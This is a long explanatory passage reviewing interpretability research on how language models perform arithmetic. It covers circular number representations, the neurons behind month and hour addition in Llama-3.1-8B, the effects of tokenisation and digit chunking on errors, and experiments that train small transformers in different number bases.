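The two numberings agree in their last digits. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12, which end in 0, 1 and 2. For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues steered only the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit. The mismatch could therefore be a consequence of decimal circles, though this doesn't explain why the model should start the week at 5.

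### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that produce the total. If *d* is the writing vector of a neuron in the layer-18 MLP and the columns of *R* are now the directions for the answer, then

$$\omega=\frac{\lVert R^\top d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

measures how much of the neuron's output goes into those directions, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Most neurons scored low. With a threshold of 0.4, which the researchers chose by eye, 28 neurons qualified for plain sums, or about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these (an hours neuron) were among the 28.

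The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, a period-10 neuron's activation pattern repeats each time the total grows by ten, and its writing vector lies mostly in the plane of the period-10 circle found with probes. Separate measurements of when a neuron is active and what it writes gave the same period for every neuron.

To see whether the neurons matter, Feucht and colleagues switched them off, and then did the opposite and switched off every other neuron in the layer-18 MLP. The table gives accuracy, with offsets of at most one cycle:

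| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

In the middle columns, removing the 28 neurons does much more damage than removing the other 99.8% of the MLP's neurons, which suggests that the damage isn't just a sign of a fragile model. For plain sums, most of the extra errors occur when both numbers are large, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

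The 28 neurons do only part of the addition, since accuracy without them is still well above guessing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in layer 21 of the instruction-tuned version of the model that respond to the last digit of a sum and to whether it is odd or even. The calculation therefore probably continues beyond layer 18, or later layers pass its result on.

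Two of the 28 neurons help show why the model has small circles as well as large ones. One responds when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when both numbers are even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer. This fits the earlier idea that small circles separate neighbouring numbers that a large circle blurs.

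The neurons are also a good candidate for the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, since each neuron multiplies what its two reading vectors pick up. In the hours task, one period-5 neuron uses its first vector to detect whether the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second to detect whether the offset leaves remainder 1 when divided by five. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one vector similarly reads the starting hour and the other reads the offset. For plain sums, all of them read a mixture of both numbers.

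A single product doesn't give the total, however. If the two readings are waves with angles α and β, then

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta=\tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\beta)+\tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\beta)$$

and the second term depends on the difference between the two inputs. Several neurons have to combine so that these unwanted terms cancel. The six period-5 neurons do appear to work together. None of them needs to point to the right answer, but the sum of their outputs points roughly to it.

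### Four hours after 18:00

Feucht and colleagues plotted the neurons' outputs when the model had to work out what time it would be four hours after 18:00. The total is 22, and the table shows what should happen on four of the circles:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the total | Totals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
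| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, or 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

The neurons' combined output pointed in approximately the right direction on each of these circles. No circle passes a carry to another, so the model can do all four small additions at the same time.

Together, the four circles narrow the total down to 2, 22, 42 and so on, which doesn't settle the answer because 02:00 and 22:00 are both times of day. The circles of period 50 and 100 could distinguish the two, but the corresponding neurons were almost inactive for this question. The model must get the approximate size of the total from elsewhere, perhaps from neurons that fell below the threshold.

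One circle with 24 positions, like a clock face, would have been enough to add four hours to 18. On that circle, 18 is at 270° and four hours are 60°, which add up to 330°, the position of 22.

### What this means for tokenisation

The words "six" and "August" contain no digits for the tokeniser to split. Their total, 14, doesn't appear in the question or the answer, and Llama's tokeniser would make it a single token if it did. So the way the tokeniser splits this prompt can't be why the model adds in base ten. The model also doesn't need to output decimal digits, such as a 1 and then a 4.

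The model also uses the same neurons to compute six months after August as it does to compute 6 + 8. It adds using circular representations with decimal periods, even though it has one with period 12. Both results suggest that the model learned a general method of addition for numbers and reuses it for months.

The hours task supports this argument less. Feucht and colleagues wrote the starting hour in digits, as in 18:00, and only the offset in words. Transplants from hours questions into plain sums already worked well at layer 16, and the researchers think this may be because the hours are literal number tokens. The argument therefore rests mainly on months, with weekdays as a less clear second case.

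These results don't show where the decimal method came from. The adder may have formed because the tokeniser split numbers into three-digit chunks throughout Llama-3.1-8B's training, or training on decimal text may have produced the same adder with any tokeniser. In either case, the model could have reused an existing adder for month questions.

Goodfire suggests that the model shares one adder between tasks because it has a limited number of parameters, so training favours reuse. This is plausible but untested. It explains why the adder is shared, but not why it works in base 10, since training would favour reusing a base-12 adder just as much.

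The model must also have learned from text that August is 8, perhaps from dates written in digits. Once it has converted August to 8, decimal addition is a natural next step, because its adder works on numbers. However, Feucht and colleagues tested only forward steps, so the model might still use the month circle for questions they did not ask, such as which month is four months before July or how many months there are from July to September.

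### Models that read one digit at a time

A similar experiment on a model with single-digit tokens would show whether the shared adder depends on three-digit chunks. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and warn that the mechanism may not generalise. Haim and McNamee's study is the closest comparison so far. It also covers Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which come from model families that split numbers into single digits. Mistral answered 85% of the month questions correctly and Qwen 70%.

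In all three models, changing the starting month at its own token affected the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last token worked in the final third. Weekdays and clock times showed the same pattern. The three models therefore process these questions in a similar order, but that order is as consistent with rotation as with decimal addition. Haim and McNamee did not look for a total such as 14.

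*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that when adding plain numbers, two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B, which all use multi-digit tokens, process the digits along separate pathways. It found the same in Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens. Gemma may therefore have the kind of adder that could work for months, but it is unknown whether Gemma uses it for them.

Mistral's mistakes don't show which method it uses either. Engels and colleagues list 19 wrong answers to month questions, and 17 of them are one month too early, such as April for four months after January. If Mistral added numbers and got a sum wrong by ten, its answer would be two months off, because ten months is two short of a year. Instead, it seems to count the starting month as the first, a mistake it could make whether it rotates around a circle or adds numbers.

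Moving totals between month questions and plain sums would be a more direct test. Mistral splits 14 into two tokens, so its first output after 6+8= is only the 1. Asking for the month three months after February avoids this problem because the total, 5, is a single digit. If moving that total into a plain sum made Mistral output 5, it would show that Mistral also turns months into numbers. Steering with probes trained on Mistral's own sums could then show whether it adds those numbers on circles of period 2, 5 and 10. If it does, a model can add months in base ten without having a single token for 14.

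## The same calculation in a different written form

Researchers can also leave a trained model as it is and change only how they write the problem. Singh and Strouse did this with the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of sums such as 8302080 + 3529456 right, but 97.8% when the same numbers had commas, as in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

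### Commas that move the chunk boundaries

Both models use a tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left. None of its tokens contains both digits and a comma, so a comma always ends a group. The tokeniser splits 8302080 into 830|208|0, but it splits the digits of 8,302,080 into 8|302|080, the same groups it would produce if it worked from the right.

Commas don't seem to help just because people often write large numbers with them. Spaces, full stops and dollar signs worked about as well, and so did the # in 8#302#080, which hardly anyone writes. The extra tokens don't seem to explain the improvement either, although they give the model more passes in which to calculate. Singh and Strouse tried putting the same number of separators in the wrong places, as in 830#208#0, which didn't help and often lowered accuracy. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs also didn't help, although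 they made the prompt almost as long as the version with commas.

The string 830#208#0 has the same chunks the model normally receives, so any further loss must come from the unusual separators. *Broken Tokens?* avoids separators by giving a model its tokens directly, and it also reports better arithmetic on large numbers when digits are grouped from the right.

Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 sums, again of numbers with seven to nine digits. Without commas, it got 844 of 900 right when the answer had as many digits as the longer number, but only 33 of 400 when a final carry made the answer one digit longer. Nearly all the wrong answers to those 400 sums had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and the wrong digit could be almost anything. With commas, it got 25 of the 1,300 wrong.

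Singh and Strouse found this pattern surprising, but the regrouping these sums require may explain it. In the sum above, the first column gives 1183, and only 118 fits into the first token, so the fourth digit, 3, has to move into the next column's token.

Misaligned chunks alone don't make the model fail, though. In 600 of the 900 easier sums, the two numbers had different lengths, so their chunks didn't line up. In 8302080 + 35294561, for example, the chunks are 830|208|0 and 352|945|61. GPT-3.5 made only 56 mistakes across all 900 sums, so it got at least 544 of these 600 right. It could evidently regroup one number to match the other, as long as the answer's chunks lined up with those of the longer number.

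Most of the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one in the last digit of a chunk, where a carry from the next chunk arrives. The total number of carries in a sum made no clear difference.

When Singh and Strouse prompted GPT-3.5 to copy out the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as if they had supplied the commas. Prompting it to put commas only in the answer helped much less. The model can therefore add well with the same parameters when the digits are suitably grouped. Its low score without commas shows that it is sensitive to format, as people who add well on paper are to misaligned columns, but it doesn't show that its addition is an artefact of tokenisation.

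Later versions of GPT-3.5 depended on the commas just as much. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 depended on them less, but the dependence increased again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model.

### Longer numbers in newer models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on much longer numbers, without separators. They gave each model 10,000 sums of two equally long numbers, from 1 to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for most errors.

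One mistake is misalignment, in which the model adds as if one number had been shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum. The other is the close carry, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Together they explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

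Misalignment depends on the tokeniser. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and it was less accurate when the length of the numbers was not a multiple of three, which leaves a chunk of one or two digits at the end of each number. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use three-digit chunks, most often shifted a number by three places, the width of one token. Gemini and Gemma, which tokenise each digit separately, usually shifted it by one place, which is also one token.

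This differs somewhat from the problem that Singh and Strouse found. When two random numbers of equal length are added, a final carry lengthens the answer about 60% of the time, whether or not the length is a multiple of three. The short chunk at the end must therefore cause some problems itself. Single-digit tokens don't solve this, because the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep track of digit positions, and that mixing chunk lengths reduces the benefit.

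Errors at close carries look more like random slips. For several models, especially Gemma 3 27B, they roughly fit a constant probability *p* of failing at each close carry, so a sum with *n* close carries is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. If *p* were 1%, a sum with fifteen close carries would be correct 86% of the time. About a fifth of columns are close, so even a fairly reliable model will often fail on a hundred-digit sum.

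Later models may well make fewer mistakes, but the 2025 results show that a tokeniser can clearly affect a model's errors even when the model adds most columns correctly.

### Dates written in digits

Chunking from the left splits 20250314 into 202|503|14, so the middle chunk contains the last digit of the year and the month. A model that reads this date must first work out which digits are the month, a step that "six months after August" doesn't require. The model may therefore fail on a date in this format before it begins any calendar arithmetic.

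Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measured how far tokenisers depart from an ideal split with one token each for the year, month and day. Their date fragmentation ratio is

$$F=0.10\,s+0.10\,d+0.05\,(N-N_b)+0.30\,\theta$$

Here *s* is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up a year, month or day, and *d* is 1 if it loses a separator. *N* is the number of tokens and $N_b$ the number in the ideal split. The last term, *θ*, ranges from 0, when the tokens match the ideal ones, to 1, when none do.

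In American order, 27 October 1606 is 10271606. Llama 3 splits this into 102|716|06, which has the ideal number of tokens, but none of them matches the month, day or year. The ratio is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. Single digits score worse, at 0.55 in the paper's table (the formula gives 0.65), even though they never mix the month with the day, as 102 does. So a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the month is hard to find.

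Across six models and four historical periods, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy was −0.61. Much of this correlation may have causes other than tokenisation. The ratio for GPT-4o's tokeniser is nearly the same for dates before 2000 (0.32) and dates from 2000 to 2009 (0.31), but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 67.9%. The questions included which team a footballer played for on a given date, so accuracy also depends on what the model knows about each period.

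Comparing different ways of writing the same date is fairer. GPT-4o-mini was right 71.2% of the time with dates like 14/03/2025 and 61.2% with dates like 14032025. Slashes prevent a chunk from combining digits from the day, month and year, much as commas separate groups of digits in large numbers. But Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy also fell, from over 70% with 2025/03/14 to the low 50s with 20250314, even though its tokeniser makes every digit a separate token in both formats. Slashes therefore help even when they don't change how the digits are tokenised, probably because they mark where the month begins and ends.

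Bhatia and colleagues also looked for the layer at which models recombine the pieces of a date. They gave Qwen2.5 models two dates in different formats and trained a linear probe to tell whether the dates were the same. For dates from 1600 to 2010, the probe reached 80% accuracy at layer 4 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 12 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. For dates from 2010 to 2025, it reached 80% at layer 17 in the larger model and at no layer in the smaller one.

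They attribute the delay for recent dates to uneven splitting of the "20" in the year, but that can't be the cause in Qwen, which reads every digit separately. More likely, the model has to compare more digits for recent dates, because two dates from 2010 to 2025 always share the first two digits of the year, while two dates drawn from four centuries usually don't. Dates from 2025 to 2599, which also span several centuries, gave the same probe results by layer as the older dates. The probe therefore measures how hard the comparison is as well as how soon the model reassembles a date.

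In Llama 3, the researchers traced the pieces of 03122025 becoming active in the order 25, 220, 031, all in layers 26 and 27, before the model classified the date as valid. This suggests that the model doesn't first assemble the pieces into a year, month and day, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated their tracing method.

A follow-up by Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, covers five languages. Using a revised ratio, it found that the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy in date arithmetic was only −0.17 in English, but −0.89 in Arabic and −0.97 in Hausa. How well a linear probe could read the year from the model's internal state was a better predictor of accuracy in English, German and Chinese.

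However, fragmentation can't be the main reason why Hausa is harder. Llama 3's tokeniser has a ratio of 0.12 for ordinary Hausa dates and 0.34 for English ones, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered 41.3% of the Hausa questions correctly and 66.7% of the English ones. The Hausa and English dates use the same digits, but the language around them differs, including month names such as Oktoba, which Gemma 3 splits into O|kt|oba. Models that learned from more Hausa text may both have better tokenisers for it and give better answers.

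### Sums posed in base 9

A prompt can also change what the digits mean without changing the tokens. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because both columns reach nine and carry. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much less accurate in the other bases. Models tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11.

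The tokeniser splits 27 the same way whatever base the prompt specifies, so a change in splitting can't explain the drop. The model's decimal features are a more likely obstacle. In base 9, 27 means twenty-five, but the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 would still place it at twenty-seven. Correct decimal addition would then give 89. The result shows that the model's skill depends on base ten, but not whether the tokeniser or decimal text causes this. Finding out would require training models in other bases from the start.

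### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has a separate method for each format or one method that sometimes gets poor inputs. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked inside three Llama 3 models to find out. They posed the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and the format made a large difference to multiplication:

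| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

To find the neurons that matter, they took problems that a model had answered correctly and replaced one neuron's activity at the last token with its activity on a different problem. They scored each neuron by

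$$\mathrm{IE}=\frac12\left(\frac{Q(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}\right)-1$$

where *r* is the right answer, *r′* is the answer to the other problem, and *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. A neuron scores highly if the swap makes the model favour the other problem's answer. A quick approximation first narrowed each layer down to 2,000 candidates, and the exact test then picked the top 200. They did this separately for each format, from layer 16 onwards.

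The three lists overlapped most when each contained only the best 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap shrank as the lists grew. So the formats share their most important neurons and differ more in the minor ones.

Naganna and colleagues also tested how much Llama-3-8B relies on the shared neurons, by fixing every other MLP neuron from layer 16 onwards at its average activity. With between 100 and 500 shared neurons per layer left unchanged, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right answer in addition and subtraction. Switching off only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that preference, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The experiments left attention and the earlier layers intact, so they concern only the later part of the calculation.

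The model solved some problems in one format but failed them in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, with about 50 neurons per layer, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The experiment supports this less directly than it seems, because the copied activity probably contained the finished answer, which a probe could read from layer 19 onwards in Llama-3-8B. The later layers evidently use these neurons the same way in every format. Showing that the failed run could have calculated correctly would require correcting only the inputs to the neurons and letting the model do the rest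 of the calculation.

The neurons' roles were also fairly stable. Under the classification of Nikankin and colleagues, 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, but the average over the four operations was 30.6%. In every format, the most common neurons for addition were those that respond to digit patterns in the answer, followed by those that respond to its remainder. The model therefore seems to keep much of its decimal method when the problem is written as a story or as code.

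All these numbers were single tokens, so the study gives little evidence about splitting. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides a better comparison because it replaced digits with number words and included models with single-digit tokens. The researchers looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that are enough to perform a task. For each task, they kept the most important 2.5% of connections and replaced the values of all the others with values from a different problem.

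The table shows how well circuits from four tasks supported sums written in digits, such as 2 * 1 + 3. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

| Model | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
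| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

In four of the five models, the circuit for arithmetic written in words, such as "two times one plus three", worked about as well as the circuit for digits. Three of these are Qwen3 models, which split 27 into the tokens 2 and 7, so sharing a circuit between formats doesn't require a single token for each number. Despite this overlap, accuracy was lower with words, at 77.2% against 90.8% with digits in Qwen3-8B.

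Kisako and colleagues argue that the circuit depends more on the task than on the input, because spelling out a sum uses the same digits but a different circuit. The table makes this less clear, since on sums the spelling circuit recovers at least 60% of what the sum's own circuit does. Both tasks require the model to read the numbers, which may explain much of this. The separation is clearer in the other direction, as the circuit for sums recovers less than half of the spelling task in every model. The scores cover only the first token of each answer. For Qwen3, the answer 27 therefore counts as soon as the model favours the 2, and the scores don't test the last digit, where periods 2, 5 and 10 matter most.

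A circuit that works in two formats could still contain two separate methods. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed sums with an unrelated task, remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit. That circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The studies of neurons and number words guard against this by searching each format separately and then comparing the results.

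Rai and colleagues ran separate searches of this kind on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for a question in words shared 35% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits from two halves of the same set of problems. In all five pairs of addition formats tested, at least one format's circuit also worked for the other format, and in three pairs both circuits worked for both formats. This suggests that the circuits share a core and differ in the connections that read each format.

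A core shared across formats is stronger evidence of a learned computation than high accuracy in every format would be, because a model could reach the same accuracy with several unrelated methods. The shared core doesn't explain why the computation is decimal. Each of these models learned with one tokeniser and mostly decimal text, and rewriting a prompt after training can't undo the effects of either.

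## Training on sums with the tokeniser or the base changed

Researchers can't change what a model learned from without training a new one. Small networks take little enough compute that researchers can train many of them with different tokenisers or number bases, and if the training data contains only arithmetic, they know exactly what each network had to learn. Fu and colleagues did this with transformers of about 300 million parameters. They started from random parameters, trained only on lines of the form *a* + *b* = *c*, and computed the loss only on the answer.

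### Answers of one token or several

In one set of runs, the numbers had one to nine digits and were split into tokens of up to three digits, so most answers took several tokens. In the other set, every number was a single token, and the networks went through the 500,500 sums with answers up to 999 about a thousand times. Fu and colleagues did both sets of runs with two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, and with two random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training.

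On the long sums, the networks learned steadily and got almost all new sums right. With both optimisers, the embeddings had sharp spikes at the expected periods, and kappa was nearly perfect for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. On the single-token sums, kappa stayed near chance for every remainder, and the spikes varied with the optimiser and the seed. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to ten. With AdamW, one network suddenly began to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens, and the other never did.

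Fu and colleagues also looked directly for a circle in the embeddings. They trained a probe to project each number's embedding onto a plane and pick the nearest of ten directions, one for each last digit. On new numbers, the probe was right 84% of the time when the model had been trained on long sums and 11% when it had been trained on single-token sums. Guessing would give 10%.

The AdamW network that learned to add solved new sums even though its embeddings had no readable decimal remainders. This agrees with the theoretical argument that training doesn't favour decimal periods when sums fit in one token. The AdamW network that never learned to add is not evidence of which features addition requires.

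But the two sets of runs differ in whether the network can memorise the sums, as well as in the number of tokens. A network can memorise half a million sums if it sees each a thousand times, but it can't do this with sums of nine-digit numbers, so the long sums put more pressure on it to learn a general method, whatever that method is.

Fu and colleagues therefore also compared two tokenisers on the same task, adding numbers with up to six digits. The usual periods appeared with three-digit chunks but not with tokens of up to six digits. However, the larger tokens need a vocabulary of about a million. At the width of the other networks, the embeddings alone would have about a billion parameters. A given three-digit token would also appear roughly 2,000 times as often as a given six-digit one. The rarity of the large tokens could explain part of the difference, especially if the network never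 learned to add with them.

Fu and colleagues' explanation for the periods in the successful runs, sums modulo 1,000, is also less certain than they suggest. It requires the chunks of the numbers being added to line up by place value. If the networks split numbers from the left, as Llama 3 does, numbers of four, five, seven or eight digits ended in a short chunk. The need to regroup digits could then have favoured periods 2, 5 and 10 by itself. Repeating the runs with numbers split from the right would show whether sums modulo 1,000 are enough to produce these periods.

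### Sums in base 15 and base 16

Fu and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16 to test whether the periods follow the numeral base. The probes predicted remainders perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

The numbers in these sums aren't rounded, so the periods can't come from a preference for round numbers. Arithmetic on written digits is enough to produce them, which makes it a second source of decimal structure, besides the statistics of ordinary text.

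The base-16 result also helps to choose between two explanations of the periods. The base-16 network did not learn periods 2, 4, 8 or 16, although they all divide 16 and so are not disturbed when a column overflows. This favours the explanation based on coprime factors, which 16 lacks, over the explanation that dividing the base is enough. The evidence covers only three bases, though. If the coprime explanation is right, base 12 should produce periods 3 and 4, and base 9 should produce none.

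A network doesn't need any of these periods to add in base 16. McCracken and colleagues showed that networks can add using waves of almost any frequency. If a network places the 4,096 numbers of up to three base-16 digits around a circle in seven turns, even and odd numbers alternate all the way round. A linear probe reading that circle therefore couldn't tell even from odd, although the network could still use it to add.

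### When the operation matters more than the base

The Collatz map halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained networks to read a number one digit at a time and write the next number in the sequence. The experiment measured how many different training numbers a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on new ones, with two seeds for each base:

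| Base | Does the outgoing carry depend on the incoming one? | Training numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | No | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | No | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | For some digits | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | For some digits | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | For some digits | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Computing 3*n* + 1 from the right means tripling each digit and adding a carry of 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the digit 2 gives 6, 7 or 8 and always carries 1. In base 8 it gives the same results but carries only if the result is 8, so a carry can travel across several digits in base 8 but not in base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted from this, before training, that bases divisible by 3 would be easier. For 5*n* + 1, the bases divisible by 5, including base 10, were the easy ones.

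No base has this advantage in ordinary addition, because in every base a column whose digits add up to one less than the base carries only if it receives a carry.

An operation can also introduce periods unrelated to the base. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on a longer version of the Collatz task that combines many steps into one. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32 but 25% in base 3. Every network still learned the same groups of numbers in the same order, and the numbers in each group shared a remainder modulo a power of 2. The base-11 network, for example, was right at least 96% of the time for numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and less than 1% of the time for other odd numbers.

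These groups come from the task, because the number of steps to combine depends on the number's last binary digits. The network can't have taken them from the notation, since the last digit of a number in base 11 doesn't determine its remainder modulo 16. The base did affect how quickly a network learned each group.

Addition has no built-in period of this kind. The sum of 508 and 716 is 1,224, and a remainder arises only when someone writes the result in columns or a tokeniser splits it into chunks. This may be why the base strongly affects the periods that networks learn for addition but has little effect on the groups they learn in the Collatz task.

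### Separating the question from the answer

Fu and colleagues' networks used the same tokeniser to read the question and write the answer, so their results don't show whether the tokenisation of the question or of the answer matters. Baeumel and colleagues varied the two separately. Their networks were much smaller, with four layers and 3.4 million parameters, and had a token for every integer from 0 to 999, so a number in the question, such as 347, could be read as one token or as three, and an answer such as 578 could be written either way. They trained networks with each of the four combinations on the same sums, with answers up to 999.

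To keep carries from complicating the comparison, they wrote digits in reverse, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A network that writes digits can then start with the units, so it never has to anticipate a carry. For each combination they trained 180 networks, using ten seeds, three learning rates (which control how much each update changes the parameters) and six settings of weight decay (which keeps the parameters small).

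In Baeumel and colleagues' learning curves for a learning rate of 0.0001, networks that answered in digits learned quickly and reliably. Those that answered in whole numbers did worse and often failed to converge, even when they read the question in digits. The researchers conclude that the difference comes from how the answer is tokenised, and that the tokenisation of the question hardly matters.

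Their results for the five best networks of each kind are less clear. These are the percentages of 500 new sums that the networks got right, first for the whole answer and then for each digit:

| Question | Answer | Whole answer | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
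| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Only the networks that neither read nor wrote separate digits did badly. The second row resembles the third, but it would resemble the fourth if all that mattered were whether the answer was written in digits. Averaged over the table, writing the answer in digits adds 7.2 percentage points and reading the question in digits adds 7.5.

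The learning rate largely explains the conflict between the curves and the table. All ten of the best networks with mixed tokenisation used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate in the plotted curves. At the lower rate, digit tokens in the answer made learning easier. At the higher rate, the best runs reached nearly perfect accuracy with digit tokens on either side. The table doesn't show how often runs succeeded, because it covers only five networks out of 180.

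Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits in their usual order, so networks that wrote the answer in digits had to start with the hundreds. The best four networks of each kind averaged 100% when answering in digits, whether the question was in digits or whole numbers. When answering in whole numbers, they averaged 95.7% on questions in digits and 89.9% on questions in whole numbers. This time the format of the answer mattered more than the format of the question. Using digits instead of whole numbers raised average accuracy by 7.2 points in the answer and 2.9 points in the question.

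Small differences between these averages are weak evidence. For a network that uses only whole numbers, reversing the digits just renames the tokens, so the task is the same in both experiments. But the network's average changed from 85.3% to 89.9%, which must be due to the choice of runs and to chance.

### Digits in the hidden states

Baeumel and colleagues also tested whether a network works out more of the answer than its next token requires. They trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the internal state at the equals sign, just before the network starts writing. With digits in reverse order, the probes could readily read only the units in networks that answer in digits, and were close to chance on the tens and hundreds. In networks that answer with a whole number, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, although they could read the units only partly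 when the network also took whole numbers as input.

This fits their hypothesis that training rewards a network only for what it must output next. With digits in the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry, and later digits did become more readable to a probe. The probe recovered the second digit 29% of the time in networks with digit tokens for both input and output, and 69% of the time in networks with whole-number tokens for input and digit tokens for output. Only the tokenisation of the question differs between these networks, so it affects the internal state too.

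The probes do not contradict Fu and colleagues' findings, because the two studies examined different stages of processing. Both used networks that handle every number as a single token. Fu and colleagues found no decimal remainders in the embeddings, which represent a number before the network has done any calculation. Baeumel and colleagues could read decimal digits in the state from which the network produces its answer.

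A state that leads the network to choose the token 578 over 999 others also determines that the tens digit is 7, just as it determines any other fact about 578. If someone assigned each token one of ten colours at random, the state would determine the colour too. The network need not have calculated the digit or the colour separately.

The two studies also tested their probes differently. Baeumel and colleagues trained theirs on 4,000 sums with at most 1,000 different answers, an average of at least four sums per answer, so a probe could partly succeed by memorising the digits of particular answers. Fu and colleagues always tested their probes on numbers left out of training, so memorising numbers was no help. The two results would be easier to compare if Baeumel and colleagues' probes were trained without any of the sums that equal, say, 578, and then tested on those sums.

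The two studies' results agree fairly well where they overlap. Baeumel and colleagues also tried circular probes, which failed on the networks that use only whole numbers but worked on the other three kinds, the same three that did well in the table. These successes don't prove that the networks add angles, because a linear map can often rearrange well-separated groups into a circle even if the network has none. The failure is more informative, since it matches the lack of a circle in Fu and colleagues' single-token networks.

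The errors support the same conclusion. When the whole-number networks got a sum wrong, the units digit was wrong about 97% of the time. GPT-J, which was trained on text, usually got the units digit right even when the sum was wrong. The whole-number networks seem to have approximated the answer without an exact remainder to correct it.

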